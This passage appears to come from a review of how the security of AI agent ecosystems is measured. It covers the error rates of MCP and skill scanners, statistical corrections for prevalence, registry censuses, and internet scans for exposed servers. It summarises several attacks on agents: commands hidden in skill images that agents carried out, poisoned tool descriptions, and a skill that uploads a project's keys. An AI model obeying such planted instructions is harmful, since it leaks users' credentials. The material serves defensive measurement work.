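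*MCP-DPT* (2026) describes Cisco's MCP scanner as a combination of text patterns and a language model. In the VIPER-MCP test, it flagged 35 of the 130 flawed servers and 32 of the 130 sound ones, so an alert was almost no evidence of a flaw. The language model judged tools by their descriptions, not their code, and marked legitimately powerful tools as unsafe. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) ran the scanner offline, with only its text patterns, on servers the researchers had tampered with. It detected 15.9% of the tampered cases and raised false alarms in 16.3% of the untampered ones. The scanner read only the list of tools that a server advertises, so it missed reworded instructions and changes to the server's internal logic.

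Tests on skills give very different results. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) used 80 malicious and 60 benign skills, and used a separate set of skills to choose how many alerts counted as a detection. *MalSkillBench* (2026) used 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) kept the scanners' settings fixed, and one of its tests used only skills from held-out sources.

| Test | Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
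|---|---|---|---|
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Cisco | 91% | 55% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench*, held-back sources | Cisco | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench*, held-back sources | SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| *MalSkillBench* | Sentry | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| *MalSkillBench* | Snyk | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| *MalSkillBench* | VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |

Cisco's skill scanner caught 91% of malicious skills in one test and 2.5% in another. The two figures shouldn't be averaged, because detection rates depend on how a test is set up. A scanner produces a list of alerts, and someone has to decide how many alerts, and how serious, make a skill malicious. A lenient rule catches more attacks but also flags more honest skills. A scanner also does better when the planted attacks resemble the ones it was designed to catch. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, adding a language model to Cisco's scanner lowered the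 share of malicious skills it caught to 85% and raised the share of benign skills it flagged to 67%.

Changing the language model inside a scanner can matter just as much. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) tested AI-Infra-Guard with three models. On one dataset, the scanner caught 73% of malicious skills with Qwen3.6, 47% with GPT-5.4 and 9.5% with DeepSeek-V4. On another dataset, it caught 97% with DeepSeek-V4. The benchmarks also contain errors. Six skills that two of them labelled malicious turned out to contain no identifiable attack, so a scanner that passed them was right.

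Researchers also keep finding places that most scanners don't read. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) hid instructions in the teaching pictures that some skills include, disguised as ordinary labels or footnotes. The hostile command did not appear in the skill's text, so a scanner that reads only text could not detect it. Across nine combinations of model and agent software, agents tried to carry out the hidden command in 43.1% of runs, compared with 26.7% when the same command was written in plain text.

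### Confirmed malicious skills

Half of the skills in a test like MalSkillBench are malicious, but the share in real marketplaces is far smaller. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) scanned 134,934 skills from LobeHub, ClawHub and Skills.sh. Their detector picks out the passages that draw most of a small model's attention and asks a larger model whether any of them is malicious. They set it to flag a skill only when it was very confident, and it flagged 359.

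Two of the researchers then read each of the 359 in full. They agreed that 131 were malicious, 80 were tools for security testing and 27 were false alarms. They could not agree about the other 121. The reported precision of 83% leaves out the disputed skills and the testing tools. The 131 malicious skills are 36% of everything the detector flagged. Of these, 82 were disguised as something useful. One was described as preparing a project for deployment, but it collected every password and key file in the project and uploaded them.

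The 131 are about one in 1,000 of the skills scanned. This is a lower bound, because the same settings caught only about half of the planted attacks in the laboratory, and the researchers were looking for malicious instructions, not malicious programs. Malicious skills still appear rare enough that even a modest false-alarm rate would produce many more false alarms than correct detections. If the Sentry scanner flagged 23.4% of benign skills here, as it did in MalSkillBench, it would raise about 31,600 false alarms while looking for a few hundred malicious skills.

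| Skills examined | Flagged | Judged malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 134,934 from three marketplaces (Etteib and colleagues) | 359 (0.27%), by one strict detector | 131 (0.10%), by two reviewers |
| 67,453 on ClawHub, May 2026 (Koc and colleagues) | 35,600 (52.8%), by at least one of three scanners | 206 (0.31%), by the registry's automated verdict |
| 2,857 on ClawHub, an earlier audit by Koi Research | no figure | 341 (11.9%), by Koi Research |

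Koc and colleagues recount an audit by Koi Research that uncovered the ClawHavoc campaign. The campaign's skills tricked users into running installers that stole credentials or gave an attacker remote control of the computer. The count of malicious skills later rose to 824 as the marketplace grew.

The 11.9% and the 0.31% can both be right. Koi Research examined a small registry with hundreds of hostile uploads. By the end of May the registry held more than 20 times as many skills, and its operators remove skills that they judge malicious, so a snapshot mostly contains skills that have survived or not yet been caught. The word "malicious" also covers different things. ClawHub, for example, labeled as malicious a skill that openly offers to get a browser past CAPTCHAs and bot detection. That may justify refusing to distribute it, but the skill does not attack the person who installs it, and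 Etteib and colleagues would probably have counted it among the 80 testing tools instead of the 131.

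## How can the share of flagged servers be corrected for scanner errors?

If someone has measured how often a scanner misses flawed servers and how often it flags sound ones, a short formula turns the share of servers it flags into an estimate of the share that are flawed. Epidemiologists have used the formula since the 1970s because medical screening tests make the same two kinds of error. Getting good error rates is much harder than doing the arithmetic, and the two largest attempts to correct MCP figures both misidentify what their error rates measure.

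### From the flagged share to the true share

If a scanner with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% checks 1,000 servers, of which 50 (5%) are flawed, it flags 45 of the flawed servers and 95 (10%) of the 950 sound ones. That makes 140 flagged servers (14%), of which only 45 (32%) are flawed. The flagged share is nearly three times the true share because sound servers outnumber flawed ones by 19 to one.

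In general, let $\pi$ be the true share of flawed servers, $p$ the share that the scanner flags, $Se$ its sensitivity and $Sp$ its specificity. Then

$$p = Se\cdot\pi + (1-Sp)(1-\pi).$$

The first term is the flawed servers that the scanner catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978. The numerator subtracts the false alarms the scanner would raise if every server were sound. In the example, the estimator gives (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 5%, the share we started with.

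The corrected share depends heavily on the scanner's specificity. If specificity is 95% instead of 90%, the same 14% flagged share gives an estimate of (0.14 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 10.6%, about double the earlier 5%. Sensitivity matters less when flaws are rare. With specificity at 90%, lowering sensitivity from 90% to 60% raises the estimate only from 5% to 8%.

If the specificity were 85%, the formula would return −1.3%. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that an impossible result like this means the error rates cannot have produced the observed share. A scanner with 85% specificity would flag at least 15% of any group of servers, even if none were flawed (as long as it flags flawed servers more often than sound ones). The error rates must therefore have been measured incorrectly, or on servers unlike those in the study.

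The formula also fails for scanners that can barely tell flawed servers from sound ones. For Cisco's MCP scanner, which did little better than chance in *VIPER-MCP*'s test, the denominator is about 0.02, so dividing by it multiplies any error in the numerator by more than 40. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the same warning about language models as judges.

Many researchers use a shortcut that needs only precision, the share of findings that turn out to be real. They multiply the flagged share by the precision, which in the example gives 14% × 45/140 = 4.5%. This is the share of servers that are both flawed and flagged, so it still has to be divided by the sensitivity to get the share that are flawed, 5%. The difference is small when the scanner misses few flawed servers.

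Multiplying the flagged share by the scanner's precision can make the figure worse when the scanner misses a lot. In Xiong and Zhang's hand-checked pool of 276 skills, the reported rates imply that the static scanner flagged about 11% and that 39% deserved a flag. The scanner's precision was 75%, so multiplying would lower the figure from 11% to 8%, further from the true 39%.

A scanner's precision also depends on the share of servers that are flawed. The scanner in the example has a precision of 32% when 5% of servers are flawed and 90% when half are. Precision measured on a benchmark full of attacks is therefore a poor estimate of precision on a registry where attacks are rare.

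### How sure a corrected figure can be

Error rates are also estimated from samples, and a small sample can make the corrected share too imprecise to be useful. Edwards and colleagues work through a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Another study had compared that test with a more reliable one and estimated the rapid test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from zero to nearly 10%. About four fifths of the variance comes from the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

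Someone testing a scanner would face the same difficulty. If the scanner left 90 of 100 servers known to be sound unflagged, its true specificity could plausibly be from 83% to 94%. With 14% of servers flagged, the corrected share would then range from zero to about 10%.

Rogan and Gladen's interval for a corrected share relies on a normal approximation. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* tests it against several alternatives and finds that it performs poorly. Most of the alternatives treat the error rates as known exactly, which they rarely are. To calculate the interval, Edwards and colleagues suggest resampling both the main sample and the validation sample many times and recalculating the corrected share each time.

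The Wilson interval is a good choice for an uncorrected share. The textbook interval estimates how much the share varies between samples and extends that far on either side of the share found. This works poorly for rare things. A researcher who finds no poisoned servers would get an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the true share is certain to be zero.

With Edwin Wilson's method, published in 1927, the researcher considers every possible true share and keeps those under which the sample would not be surprising. When a sample of $n$ contains no cases, the 95% interval runs from zero to $3.84/(n+3.84)$, so finding none in 100 is compatible with a true share of up to 3.7%. The interval accounts only for chance variation in sampling. If the scanner cannot detect the cases it is meant to find, a larger sample only gives a narrower interval around the wrong number.

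### The registry census

Kraishan's census of the official registry corrects its figures more carefully than any other study of MCP servers. Kraishan could get code for 14,353 of the registry's 21,643 servers (66.3%) and left the others out of every denominator instead of assuming they were clean. The scanner checked up to 40 files per repository against 31 text patterns in eight classes. It raised 4,719 findings on 2,183 servers (15.2% of those scanned), and 1,599 servers (11.14%) had at least one finding in a class that Kraishan rates as high severity.

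Kraishan then hand-checked 42 findings from each of the seven classes with findings, and 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing, for a total of 414 labels. Undecidable findings counted as false alarms. One person did all the labelling, so it is unknown how often a second reader would have disagreed.

| Weakness | Severity | Precision | Servers flagged | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
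| Network access without a login | high | 0.71 | 9.57% | 6.83% |
| Forwarding the caller's credential | high | 0.79 | 0.68% | 0.54% |
| Command injection | high | 0.17 | 1.06% | 0.18% |
| Hidden instructions in tool descriptions | high | – | 0 | – |
| Over-broad rights | medium | 0.24 | 0.88% | 0.21% |
| Careless handling of passwords and keys | medium | 0.38 | 0.69% | 0.26% |
| Fetching any web address it is given | medium | 0.71 | 1.33% | 0.95% |
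| Library versions not fixed | low | 0.93 | 2.96% | 2.75% |

Precision is highest where the matched pattern is itself the weakness, such as a line that lets a project accept any version of a library. It is lowest where the danger depends on other parts of the program, as with command injection, where 35 of the 42 findings were false. Kraishan concludes that raw percentages from different scanners can't be compared unless someone has measured precision for each class of weakness.

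The 7.6% is the sum of the corrected high-severity classes (6.83 + 0.54 + 0.18). Nine tenths of it is network access without a login, which covers code that accepts connections from anywhere, turns authentication off, or takes requests from any website. These are patterns in source code, and Kraishan did not contact any of the servers. Trend Micro doesn't count a missing login as a vulnerability, and leaving out that class would reduce the figure to 0.7%.

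Kraishan found no poisoned tool descriptions and puts the upper end of the interval at 0.027%, using all 14,353 servers as the denominator. But the scanner looks for poisoning in tool definitions recovered from the code, and it recovered them from only 4,238 of 13,051 repositories. With 4,238 as the denominator, the upper end is about 0.09%. Li and Gao found suspicious phrases in 0.06% of servers, which would fall within the wider interval.

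Neither bound is much use for estimating poisoning that the patterns can't recognise. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of language models that check the work of AI agents, makes the general point that when a checker reports a rate of zero, no correction can bound the true rate without independent human labels. Kraishan's finding of zero is decent evidence that crude, openly worded poisoning is rare in the registry, and Kraishan claims no more than that.

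### Flaws that the census missed

The census uses the precision shortcut, so it removes false alarms but adds nothing back for missed flaws. Kraishan acknowledges this and calls the corrected shares lower bounds. The scanner seems to miss very little, since only two of the 120 unflagged files contained a real problem, a rate of 1.7% (Wilson interval 0.5% to 5.9%). Kraishan treats this rate as a limit on how far the corrected shares fall below the true ones.

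That rate is per file, whereas the 7.6% is a share of servers. The census covered 248,817 files, or about 17 per server. If each unflagged file has a 1 in 60 chance of hiding a missed flaw, independently of the others, the share of servers with at least one is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{60}\right)^{17.3} \approx 25\%.$$

Both misses were in a high-severity class, so adding these servers to the 7.6% would give about 31%. Kraishan does not report this figure, which is recalculated from the published counts.

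The estimate is probably too high, because it treats missed flaws as independent. A programmer who makes a mistake in one file tends to repeat it in the next, which puts several missed flaws in the same server. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) shows how much assuming independence can distort a figure. About 1.5% of registry entries changed on a typical day. If each day's changes were independent, 36% of entries would have changed within 30 days, but only 11.9% did, because the same few servers kept changing. If missed flaws were so clustered that they filled whole servers, they would affect under 2% of servers. The true high-severity share could then be anywhere from about 8% to about 31%, even before allowing for the uncertainty in a rate based on two files.

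Kraishan also reports a recall (sensitivity) of 94% to 100% per class, which seems to contradict this, but the figure holds only inside the labelled sample, where flagged files are heavily over-represented. Medical researchers call this verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of 500 people screened for cancer. Doctors take biopsies from 75 of the 100 people with abnormal scans and find cancer in 50. They take biopsies from only 40 of the 400 with normal scans and find cancer in 5. Among the people with biopsies, the scans detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Applying the same rates to everyone screened gives about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones, which lowers the sensitivity to 57%.

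The same reasoning applies to the census. At the average precision of 56%, roughly 2,600 of its 4,719 findings are real. At least 244,000 files went unflagged, and if one in 60 of them contains a missed flaw, that makes about 4,100 missed flaws. The sensitivity per file would then be about 40%. This estimate is fragile because it rests on a handful of misses, a problem Cronin and Vickers warn about. With only one missed flaw in the 120 files, it would be 57%. The ends of the Wilson interval give roughly 15% and 70%, and none of these figures is near 94%.

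Both flaws the scanner missed involved forwarding a caller's credential, a weakness it flagged in only 98 servers. Unless the 120 files were unusual, the scanner must miss most cases of that weakness.

The precision figures, like those of Chen and colleagues, are for individual findings, not servers. Flagged servers averaged more than two findings each, but Kraishan labelled at most one per server, which also makes the corrected figures somewhat low.

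### What changed between versions

Kraishan found that 51.1% of servers had changed between versions, but this covers only the 8,900 servers with more than one version, which are less than half of the registry. Of those 8,900, 40.6% had changed "silently", meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the text or the destination changed. Most of these changes are less worrying than the term suggests, because any rewritten description counts as silent, and 3,242 servers, nine tenths of the silent group, had rewritten theirs. Bharti notes that the registry limits descriptions to 100 characters, so many of these edits must be small.

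The 370 servers (4.2%) that moved their network address to a different host are more worrying. For anyone who had installed one, the same name would now lead to another machine, and the protocol would not notify them. An attacker who bought or stole a trusted server could make the same change. Kraishan thinks most of the 370 were routine moves, but the registry cannot distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

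Different denominators explain most of the apparent disagreement between Kraishan and Bharti about how stable the registry is. The 4,547 servers behind Kraishan's 51.1% are only 21% of the whole registry. Bharti followed the registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026, counted any change to an entry, and found that 25% of the servers observed often enough had changed.

A hand label applies only to the version that the scanner read, so a security finding can become outdated when the text changes. Bharti found that 3.3% of descriptions changed within 30 days, so a finding about a description will usually still match the published text a month later. The tools behind the description are less stable. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared successive releases of MCP servers and found that 32.5% of the original tools had changed by the latest version and another 22.1% had been removed. The registry doesn't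 record tool definitions, so Kraishan's census could not detect these changes.

Kraishan found that servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding. If 10% of the stable servers had such a finding, about 25% of the changing ones would. Kraishan reads both as signs of careless maintenance and claims no causal link. Another possible explanation is that the scanner's error rates differ between the groups. The comparison uses raw findings, and a larger code base gives every pattern more chances to match by mistake. A scanner that wrongly flagged one sound file in 100 would flag 16% of sound servers with 17 files each, but only 3% of those with three. If the servers that change often are also larger, false alarms would produce some of the difference. Edwards and colleagues advise measuring error rates separately for each group in such a case, which would take many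 more than 414 labels.

The same caution applies to popularity. Kraishan reported high-severity findings on 7.5% of servers in the most-starred tenth and 18.6% in the second-least-starred tenth, with no steady trend in between. In a statistical model that adjusted for size and age, servers with more stars did somewhat better, but all the variables together explained very little about which servers had findings.

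### Trend Micro's sweep of 19,000 repositories

Applying the error rate for findings to the share of flagged servers can make the corrected figure wrong by a factor of ten. *We Scanned 19 MCP Servers. Here's What We Found*, from the security site getcommit.dev, describes 862 findings on 16 of 19 popular servers. The researchers checked every finding by hand and confirmed flaws in two servers. Their table lists eight findings for those two, so at most about 1% of the findings were real. Multiplying the 84% of servers that had findings by 1% would suggest that under 1% of the servers were flawed, when at least two of the 19 (11%) were. The scanner also gave its top score of 100 to eight repositories, none of which had a critical flaw in its working code.

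Trend Micro's estimate for the whole ecosystem contains a similar mix-up, because it applies a share of findings to a count of repositories. A stricter agent reviewed a sample of 2,287 of the roughly 15,000 findings remaining from the first agent and kept 438. People read all 438 and confirmed 93 as exploitable. Trend Micro multiplied 93/2,287, or 4.1%, by the sweep's 19,000 repositories to get about 770, which it describes as roughly 4% of repositories.

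But 4.1% is a share of findings, and there are about 15,000 findings, not 19,000. If the first agent had reported twice as many findings with the same accuracy, the sweep would have found twice as many real flaws, though Trend Micro's method would still have given 770.

Scaling the 93 confirmed flaws up from 2,287 findings to the correct total of 15,000 gives about 610 exploitable flaws, or between 500 and 740 allowing for sampling error. Estimating the number of affected repositories requires knowing how many the 93 flaws came from. Trend Micro mentions 68 repositories in a table caption, and its percentages fit that number. Of the repositories with confirmed flaws, 42.6% showed signs of AI-written code (29 of 68) and 3% showed AI bot activity (2 of 68). Scaling up 68 in the same way gives about 450 repositories, or 2.4% of all repositories.

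That is an upper limit on the number of repositories expected to contain the 610 flaws. A repository with several real flaws is more likely to be sampled, so scaling up from the sample overcounts such repositories. These figures are recalculated from Trend Micro's published counts, and Trend Micro has not published them itself.

The recalculated figure covers only flaws that both agents accepted. Nobody read the 1,849 findings the stricter agent discarded. Trend Micro allows for real flaws among them by assuming that the stricter agent kept between 60% and 100% of the real flaws. At 60%, the 450 repositories become about 740. That assumption implies that at most 3.4% of the discarded findings were real. If 5% were, the number of flaws would double. Reading a couple of hundred discarded findings would have shown whether that was plausible. Flaws the first agent missed are absent from every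 version of the estimate.

The result also depends on what the reviewers counted as exploitable. They set aside 56% of the 438 findings because the agent had ignored the context, for example by reporting that an attacker could write to a database through a server whose users were already allowed to write to it. Trend Micro concedes that some of these findings could still be exploitable. Another 17% concerned missing logins, which the agent had been told to ignore.

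TrendAI's follow-up reports "confirmed" security issues in 2,259 servers, five times the recalculated number of repositories, in a population about half the size. TrendAI doesn't say that anyone checked these issues by hand. If the findings were no more accurate than those in the sweep, most of the 2,259 servers have only unconfirmed alerts.

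## How does an internet-wide scan find exposed agents?

Researchers can't tell from source code whether anyone is running a server or whether strangers can reach it. They find out by scanning the internet, which means sending messages to huge numbers of addresses and recording the responses. Many search the databases of companies that scan continuously, such as Censys and Shodan, instead of running their own scans. Researchers mostly look for MCP servers, but an agent such as OpenClaw can also be exposed if its owner leaves its control page open to the internet.

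### From an address to a database entry

Each internet address has about 65,000 numbered ports, and a different program can listen on each. IPv4, the older and still dominant type of address, has about 4.3 billion addresses, so there are about 280 trillion combinations of address and port. Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Censys*, describe how their company scans them. Censys sends about 26.5 million probes a second, and at that rate one pass over every combination would take about four months. It therefore checks about 200 important ports on every address and 300 ports on cloud networks each day, and works through the full range over about nine months. It also uses statistical models to help decide where else to look.

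A probe is the first message of an ordinary connection. A reply shows that something accepts connections there, but firewalls and similar equipment often reply on behalf of machines that run nothing. Censys therefore connects again wherever it gets a reply. It waits to see whether the program sends anything unprompted, then tries the protocol that normally uses that port, then other common ones. An email server, for example, can be identified by the email error it returns to a web request. Once Censys recognises the protocol, it completes the opening exchange, or handshake, and stores the details.

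The next step is to remove duplicates. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that over a third of the entries in two rival databases, FOFA and Netlas, repeated an address and port already listed. The same server can also appear at several addresses, which is harder to spot. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed repeated pairs of address and port at the start. When they later examined 1,118 servers by hand, they still discarded 387 (35%) as redundant, for example because a server answered at both its domain name and its IP address.

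Finally, the operator has to remove services that have gone offline. Censys contacts every service it knows by address at least once a day. If one doesn't answer, Censys tries again from other locations over the next 24 hours, and deletes the entry after 72 hours without an answer. A shorter wait would remove services with only a brief outage, while a longer one would leave more dead entries in the count. Censys revisits services it reaches by name only about once a month. That may be too slow for MCP servers, since Padilla found 41.6% of confirmed servers gone after three days.

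### Why MCP servers are hard to find

MCP has no port of its own, and remote MCP servers are web services, which can run on any port. *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024), a review of the free scanning tool, reports that only 3% of services using HTTP, the basic web protocol, are on port 80, HTTP's official port.

After finding a web service, a scanner must also request the right path, the part of a web address after the name. Cruz's *It's 2 AM* describes a search by the security company Bitsight, whose scanner has recorded hundreds of millions of web endpoints. Testing them all would have taken too long, so the team tested only those with "mcp" in their names or with response headers typical of MCP software, trying three paths on each: /mcp, /sse and the root. This is a sensible way to save time, but it limits the search to endpoints that look like MCP servers. If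 the dental practice's billing server had an ordinary name and answered at /billing/tools, the search could miss it because of either its name or its path.

Scanning by address also misses servers that can be reached only by name. A hosting company may serve thousands of customers from one address and use the name in each request to choose which customer's program responds. A scanner that has only the address gets an error page or somebody else's site. Censys found that 38.5% of the MCP services in its April 2026 scan were reachable only by name, and one address served 177 of them. The true share is probably higher, because the scan could include such a server only if Censys already knew its name.

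Scanners find domain names in web redirects, records of name lookups, and public logs of the certificates that websites use for encryption. The certificate logs are incomplete because a hosting platform can cover all its customers with one certificate, and the log then doesn't list them individually. Padilla combined eleven sources, including certificate logs, package registries, MCP catalogues and three scan databases. The run of 21 July 2026 produced 3,948 candidates, of which 464 (12%) were live MCP servers. Three days later, only 296 of 4,110 candidates (7%) were.

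### Fingerprint or handshake

The quickest way to identify MCP servers is to search for a fingerprint, a pattern in a service's response. Knostic, a security company, wrote more than 100 search filters for Shodan, some of which look for the protocol's name. Searching stored responses takes little effort and doesn't require the researcher to contact the servers. But filters that look for the protocol's name can also match web pages about MCP.

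A handshake is a stricter test, in which the scanner sends MCP's opening message and checks that the reply has the right form. Zhou and colleagues used fingerprints to collect 28,715 candidates from FOFA and Shodan, and 7,973 of them (28%) passed this test. Some of the other 72% were probably MCP servers that had gone offline or used a path the test didn't try. Two researchers then reviewed 100 of the 7,973 by hand and found one that was not an MCP server. The 95% Wilson interval for the error rate among confirmed servers is 0.2% to 5.4%.

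Narrow fingerprints can do much better than 28%. Knostic's Goldberg reports that a Shodan search found 1,862 servers and that all 119 checked by hand listed their tools without authentication. If those 119 were a random sample, probably no more than about 3% of the 1,862 would be false matches.

Broad fingerprints can produce mostly false matches. In August 2024, Durumeric and colleagues compared how many exposed industrial control systems each scan engine reported with how many answered in the right protocol. Shodan reported 216,000 devices running CODESYS, a system for programming industrial controllers. It had labelled anything on port 2455 whose response contained the words "operating" and "system", which matched hundreds of thousands of ordinary web servers. Only 2,600 devices, or 1.2%, passed validation. Censys reported 2,700, of which 2,500 were real, so Shodan found slightly more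 real devices but also reported about 80 false ones for each real one. Censys did worse on another protocol, DIGI, where only 7,500 of its 21,000 reported services passed.

A handshake can miss servers that require a login, because they may refuse the opening message. Censys notes that its scan could not have listed the tools of services that properly used MCP's login system, so its results lean towards servers that are open to anyone. Padilla confirmed a server only if it accepted the opening message, so a server whose owner added a login between two runs could count as having disappeared, although its security had improved. Some of the 41.6% counted as having disappeared may be such servers.

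A scanner's opening message can also affect the server's reply. In MCP's old handshake, the client proposes a version of the protocol, and a server that supports that version replies with the same one. Censys found that 89.4% of services replied with the version dated 26 March 2025, and took this as a sign that most had adopted the latest release. But the figure may mostly reflect the version that Censys's probe proposed, and Zhou and colleagues list two later releases, from June and November 2025.

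The protocol's July 2026 revision removed the greeting, which makes older probes even less reliable. According to Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026), a server that supports only the new version rejects the old greeting with "400 Bad Request", an error that any web server might return for a request it doesn't understand. The server should list the versions it supports in that error, but it doesn't have to. A scanner can cover both old and new servers by sending a new-style request first and falling back to the old greeting if the reply doesn't follow the new rules. The natural first request is *server/discover*, which asks for a server's capabilities and which every new-version server must support.

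An unchanged scan would miss any servers that stop accepting the old greeting, though servers may continue to accept it. Servers could change quickly, because Model Context Protocol (2026) released its new version together with updated programming libraries for TypeScript, Python, Go and C#.

### How much of the internet a scan sees

Nobody has a complete list of internet services to check a scan against, so Durumeric and colleagues built an approximate one. For a week from 20 August 2024, they used ZMap to probe a random 0.1% of all combinations of IPv4 address and port. Censys's database contained 98% of the services they found on the ten most popular ports and 97% of those on the top 100, but only 62% of those across all ports.

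The random sample is the best part of this evaluation because it doesn't depend on any engine's predictions of where services are. But it covers only services that answer at an IP address, so none of the three percentages applies to MCP servers reachable only by hostname. Scanning also misses some services, and according to *Ten Years of ZMap*, a scan that sends one probe to each target misses about 2.7% of web hosts.

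The result also depends heavily on which hosts researchers leave out. Some hosts answer on every port with nearly identical fake services. *LZR* (2023) mentions "tarpits", which people set up to trick scanners, and network equipment that behaves similarly. Durumeric and colleagues removed hosts that gave such answers on more than 20 ports. These were only 0.2% of hosts, but their fake services outnumbered the legitimate ones.

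By a rough calculation from the published totals, Censys's coverage would have been about 18% without the filter, instead of 62%. The sample found 4.1 million services, apparently before the filtering, which scales up to 4.1 billion for all of IPv4. Censys had an estimated 730 million live services, about 18% of that. If those were 62% of the real total, there were about 1.2 billion real services, and some 70% of what the sample found was fake.

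Durumeric and colleagues also compared Censys with four rivals. They looked up 10,000 random addresses in each database and tried to contact every service listed there.

| Engine | Services reported | Still live | Not duplicates | Live, distinct services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 794 million | 92% | 100% | 730 million |
| Shodan | 810 million | 68% | 100% | 550 million |
| FOFA | 3.1 billion | 20% | 65% | 403 million |
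| ZoomEye | 3.5 billion | 10% | 99% | 346 million |
| Netlas | 877 million | 49% | 63% | 270 million |

The last column is the product of the other three. ZoomEye reported more than four times as many services as Censys but had fewer than half as many live ones, and some of its entries were over three years old.

All seven people who wrote the paper work for Censys, and the test suits their product because it rewards fresh data and Censys puts more effort than its rivals into deleting dead entries. As precautions, the researchers ran the checks from a separate network, tried a second tool on some of the results, and compared each engine's accuracy with the last-seen dates it listed for its services. Those dates don't depend on Censys's software, and they gave the same ranking. The order of the engines is therefore fairly convincing, but the exact percentages are less so because the checks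 used Censys's own implementations of the protocols.

### What else distorts a count

A honeypot, a decoy service set up to attract and record attackers, can pass any handshake if its maker has implemented the protocol. Censys found an MCP server called "prod-corp-mcp-server" on 18 hosts. It offered database settings and what looked like access keys, and Censys concluded that it was probably a honeypot or a made-up test. The name and the fake keys made this one recognizable, but a scan would count a more carefully made decoy as an exposed server.

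Cloud services come and go quickly. *Cloud Watching* (Izhikevich, Tran and colleagues, 2023) notes that more than a third of public IPv4 services are in the cloud, where providers reuse addresses. An old scan entry may therefore point to a different customer's machine. Scanners also take time to find new services. When Durumeric and colleagues started 100 honeypots on Google's cloud in September 2024, Censys took 12.3 hours on average to find them and Shodan took 76.5.

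If MCP servers disappear at a steady rate, with 41.6% gone after three days as Padilla's two runs suggest, about 9% would be gone within 12.3 hours and 44% within 76.5 hours. A slower scanner would miss those servers. Both percentages are probably too high, since the servers Padilla counted as lost may include some that added a login or failed to respond once.

Blocking and the scanner's location matter less. Some networks refuse traffic from known scanners, and scanning more aggressively leads to more blocking. *Ten Years of ZMap* reports that even the worst-affected scanners lose under 5% of services this way, mostly at a handful of small providers. Temporary faults along the route cause other losses. A second probe from the same place often fails too, so the review recommends scanning from two or three distant locations. Censys scans from Chicago, Frankfurt and Hong Kong.

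### Estimating what every scan missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with two scan engines. Suppose engine A finds 60,000 exposed servers, engine B finds 50,000, and 30,000 appear in both lists. Together they have found 80,000 different servers. B found half of A's servers, so if B finds half of all servers, its 50,000 imply a total of 100,000. In general,

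$$N = \frac{n_A \times n_B}{m} = \frac{60{,}000 \times 50{,}000}{30{,}000} = 100{,}000,$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers that each engine found and $m$ is the number that both found. The estimate adds 20,000 servers that neither engine saw.

The formula assumes that a server in A's list is no more likely than any other to be in B's. Scan engines break this assumption because they tend to find the same easily found servers. The table shows how large the resulting error can be. In the table's example, the two engines find servers independently within each group.

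| Servers | True number | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On common ports | 50,000 | 40,000 | 35,000 | 28,000 |
| On other ports | 150,000 | 20,000 | 15,000 | 2,000 |
| All | 200,000 | 60,000 | 50,000 | 30,000 |

The totals for A, B and both are the same as before, so the formula still gives 100,000, but the true number is 200,000. Applying the formula to each group separately would give the right answer. Researchers can do this only if they know what makes a server hard to find, and it still wouldn't count servers that neither engine could ever find, such as those whose names never appear in public.

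Real engines show the same pattern. Censys's database contained 96% of the live services in Shodan's. If Shodan's services were typical, Censys would be missing only 4% of the internet's live services, but the random sample showed it was missing 38%.

Repeating the same search is no better. Padilla's third run found 464 servers and the fourth found 296, of which 271 were also in the third. The formula gives a total of about 507, but Censys had more than 21,000 MCP servers in its database by then, and Padilla treats that as the better guide to the population's size. Both runs used the same eleven sources, so the fourth mostly found servers that the third had already found.

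The estimate can also be too high. This would happen if A looked for servers mainly by name and B mainly by address, because they would have few servers in common.

Stale entries can make the estimate too high or too low. If 20,000 of A's 60,000 servers no longer exist and B has already deleted them, the correct calculation is 40,000 × 50,000 / 30,000, or about 67,000, so the estimate of 100,000 is too high. If the 20,000 dead servers are instead in both lists, the correct calculation is 40,000 × 30,000 / 10,000, or 120,000, so the estimate is too low. Researchers can avoid this by contacting every server on either list on the same day, with the same handshake, and removing those that don't answer before they count the overlap.

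## Why do counts of exposed agents and servers differ so much?

People run OpenClaw, the agent whose skill registry is ClawHub, on their own computers or rented servers and talk to it through apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. Scans find it through its web control page. Between 31 January and 1 June 2026, published counts of exposed OpenClaw agents ranged from 21,639 to 605,904.

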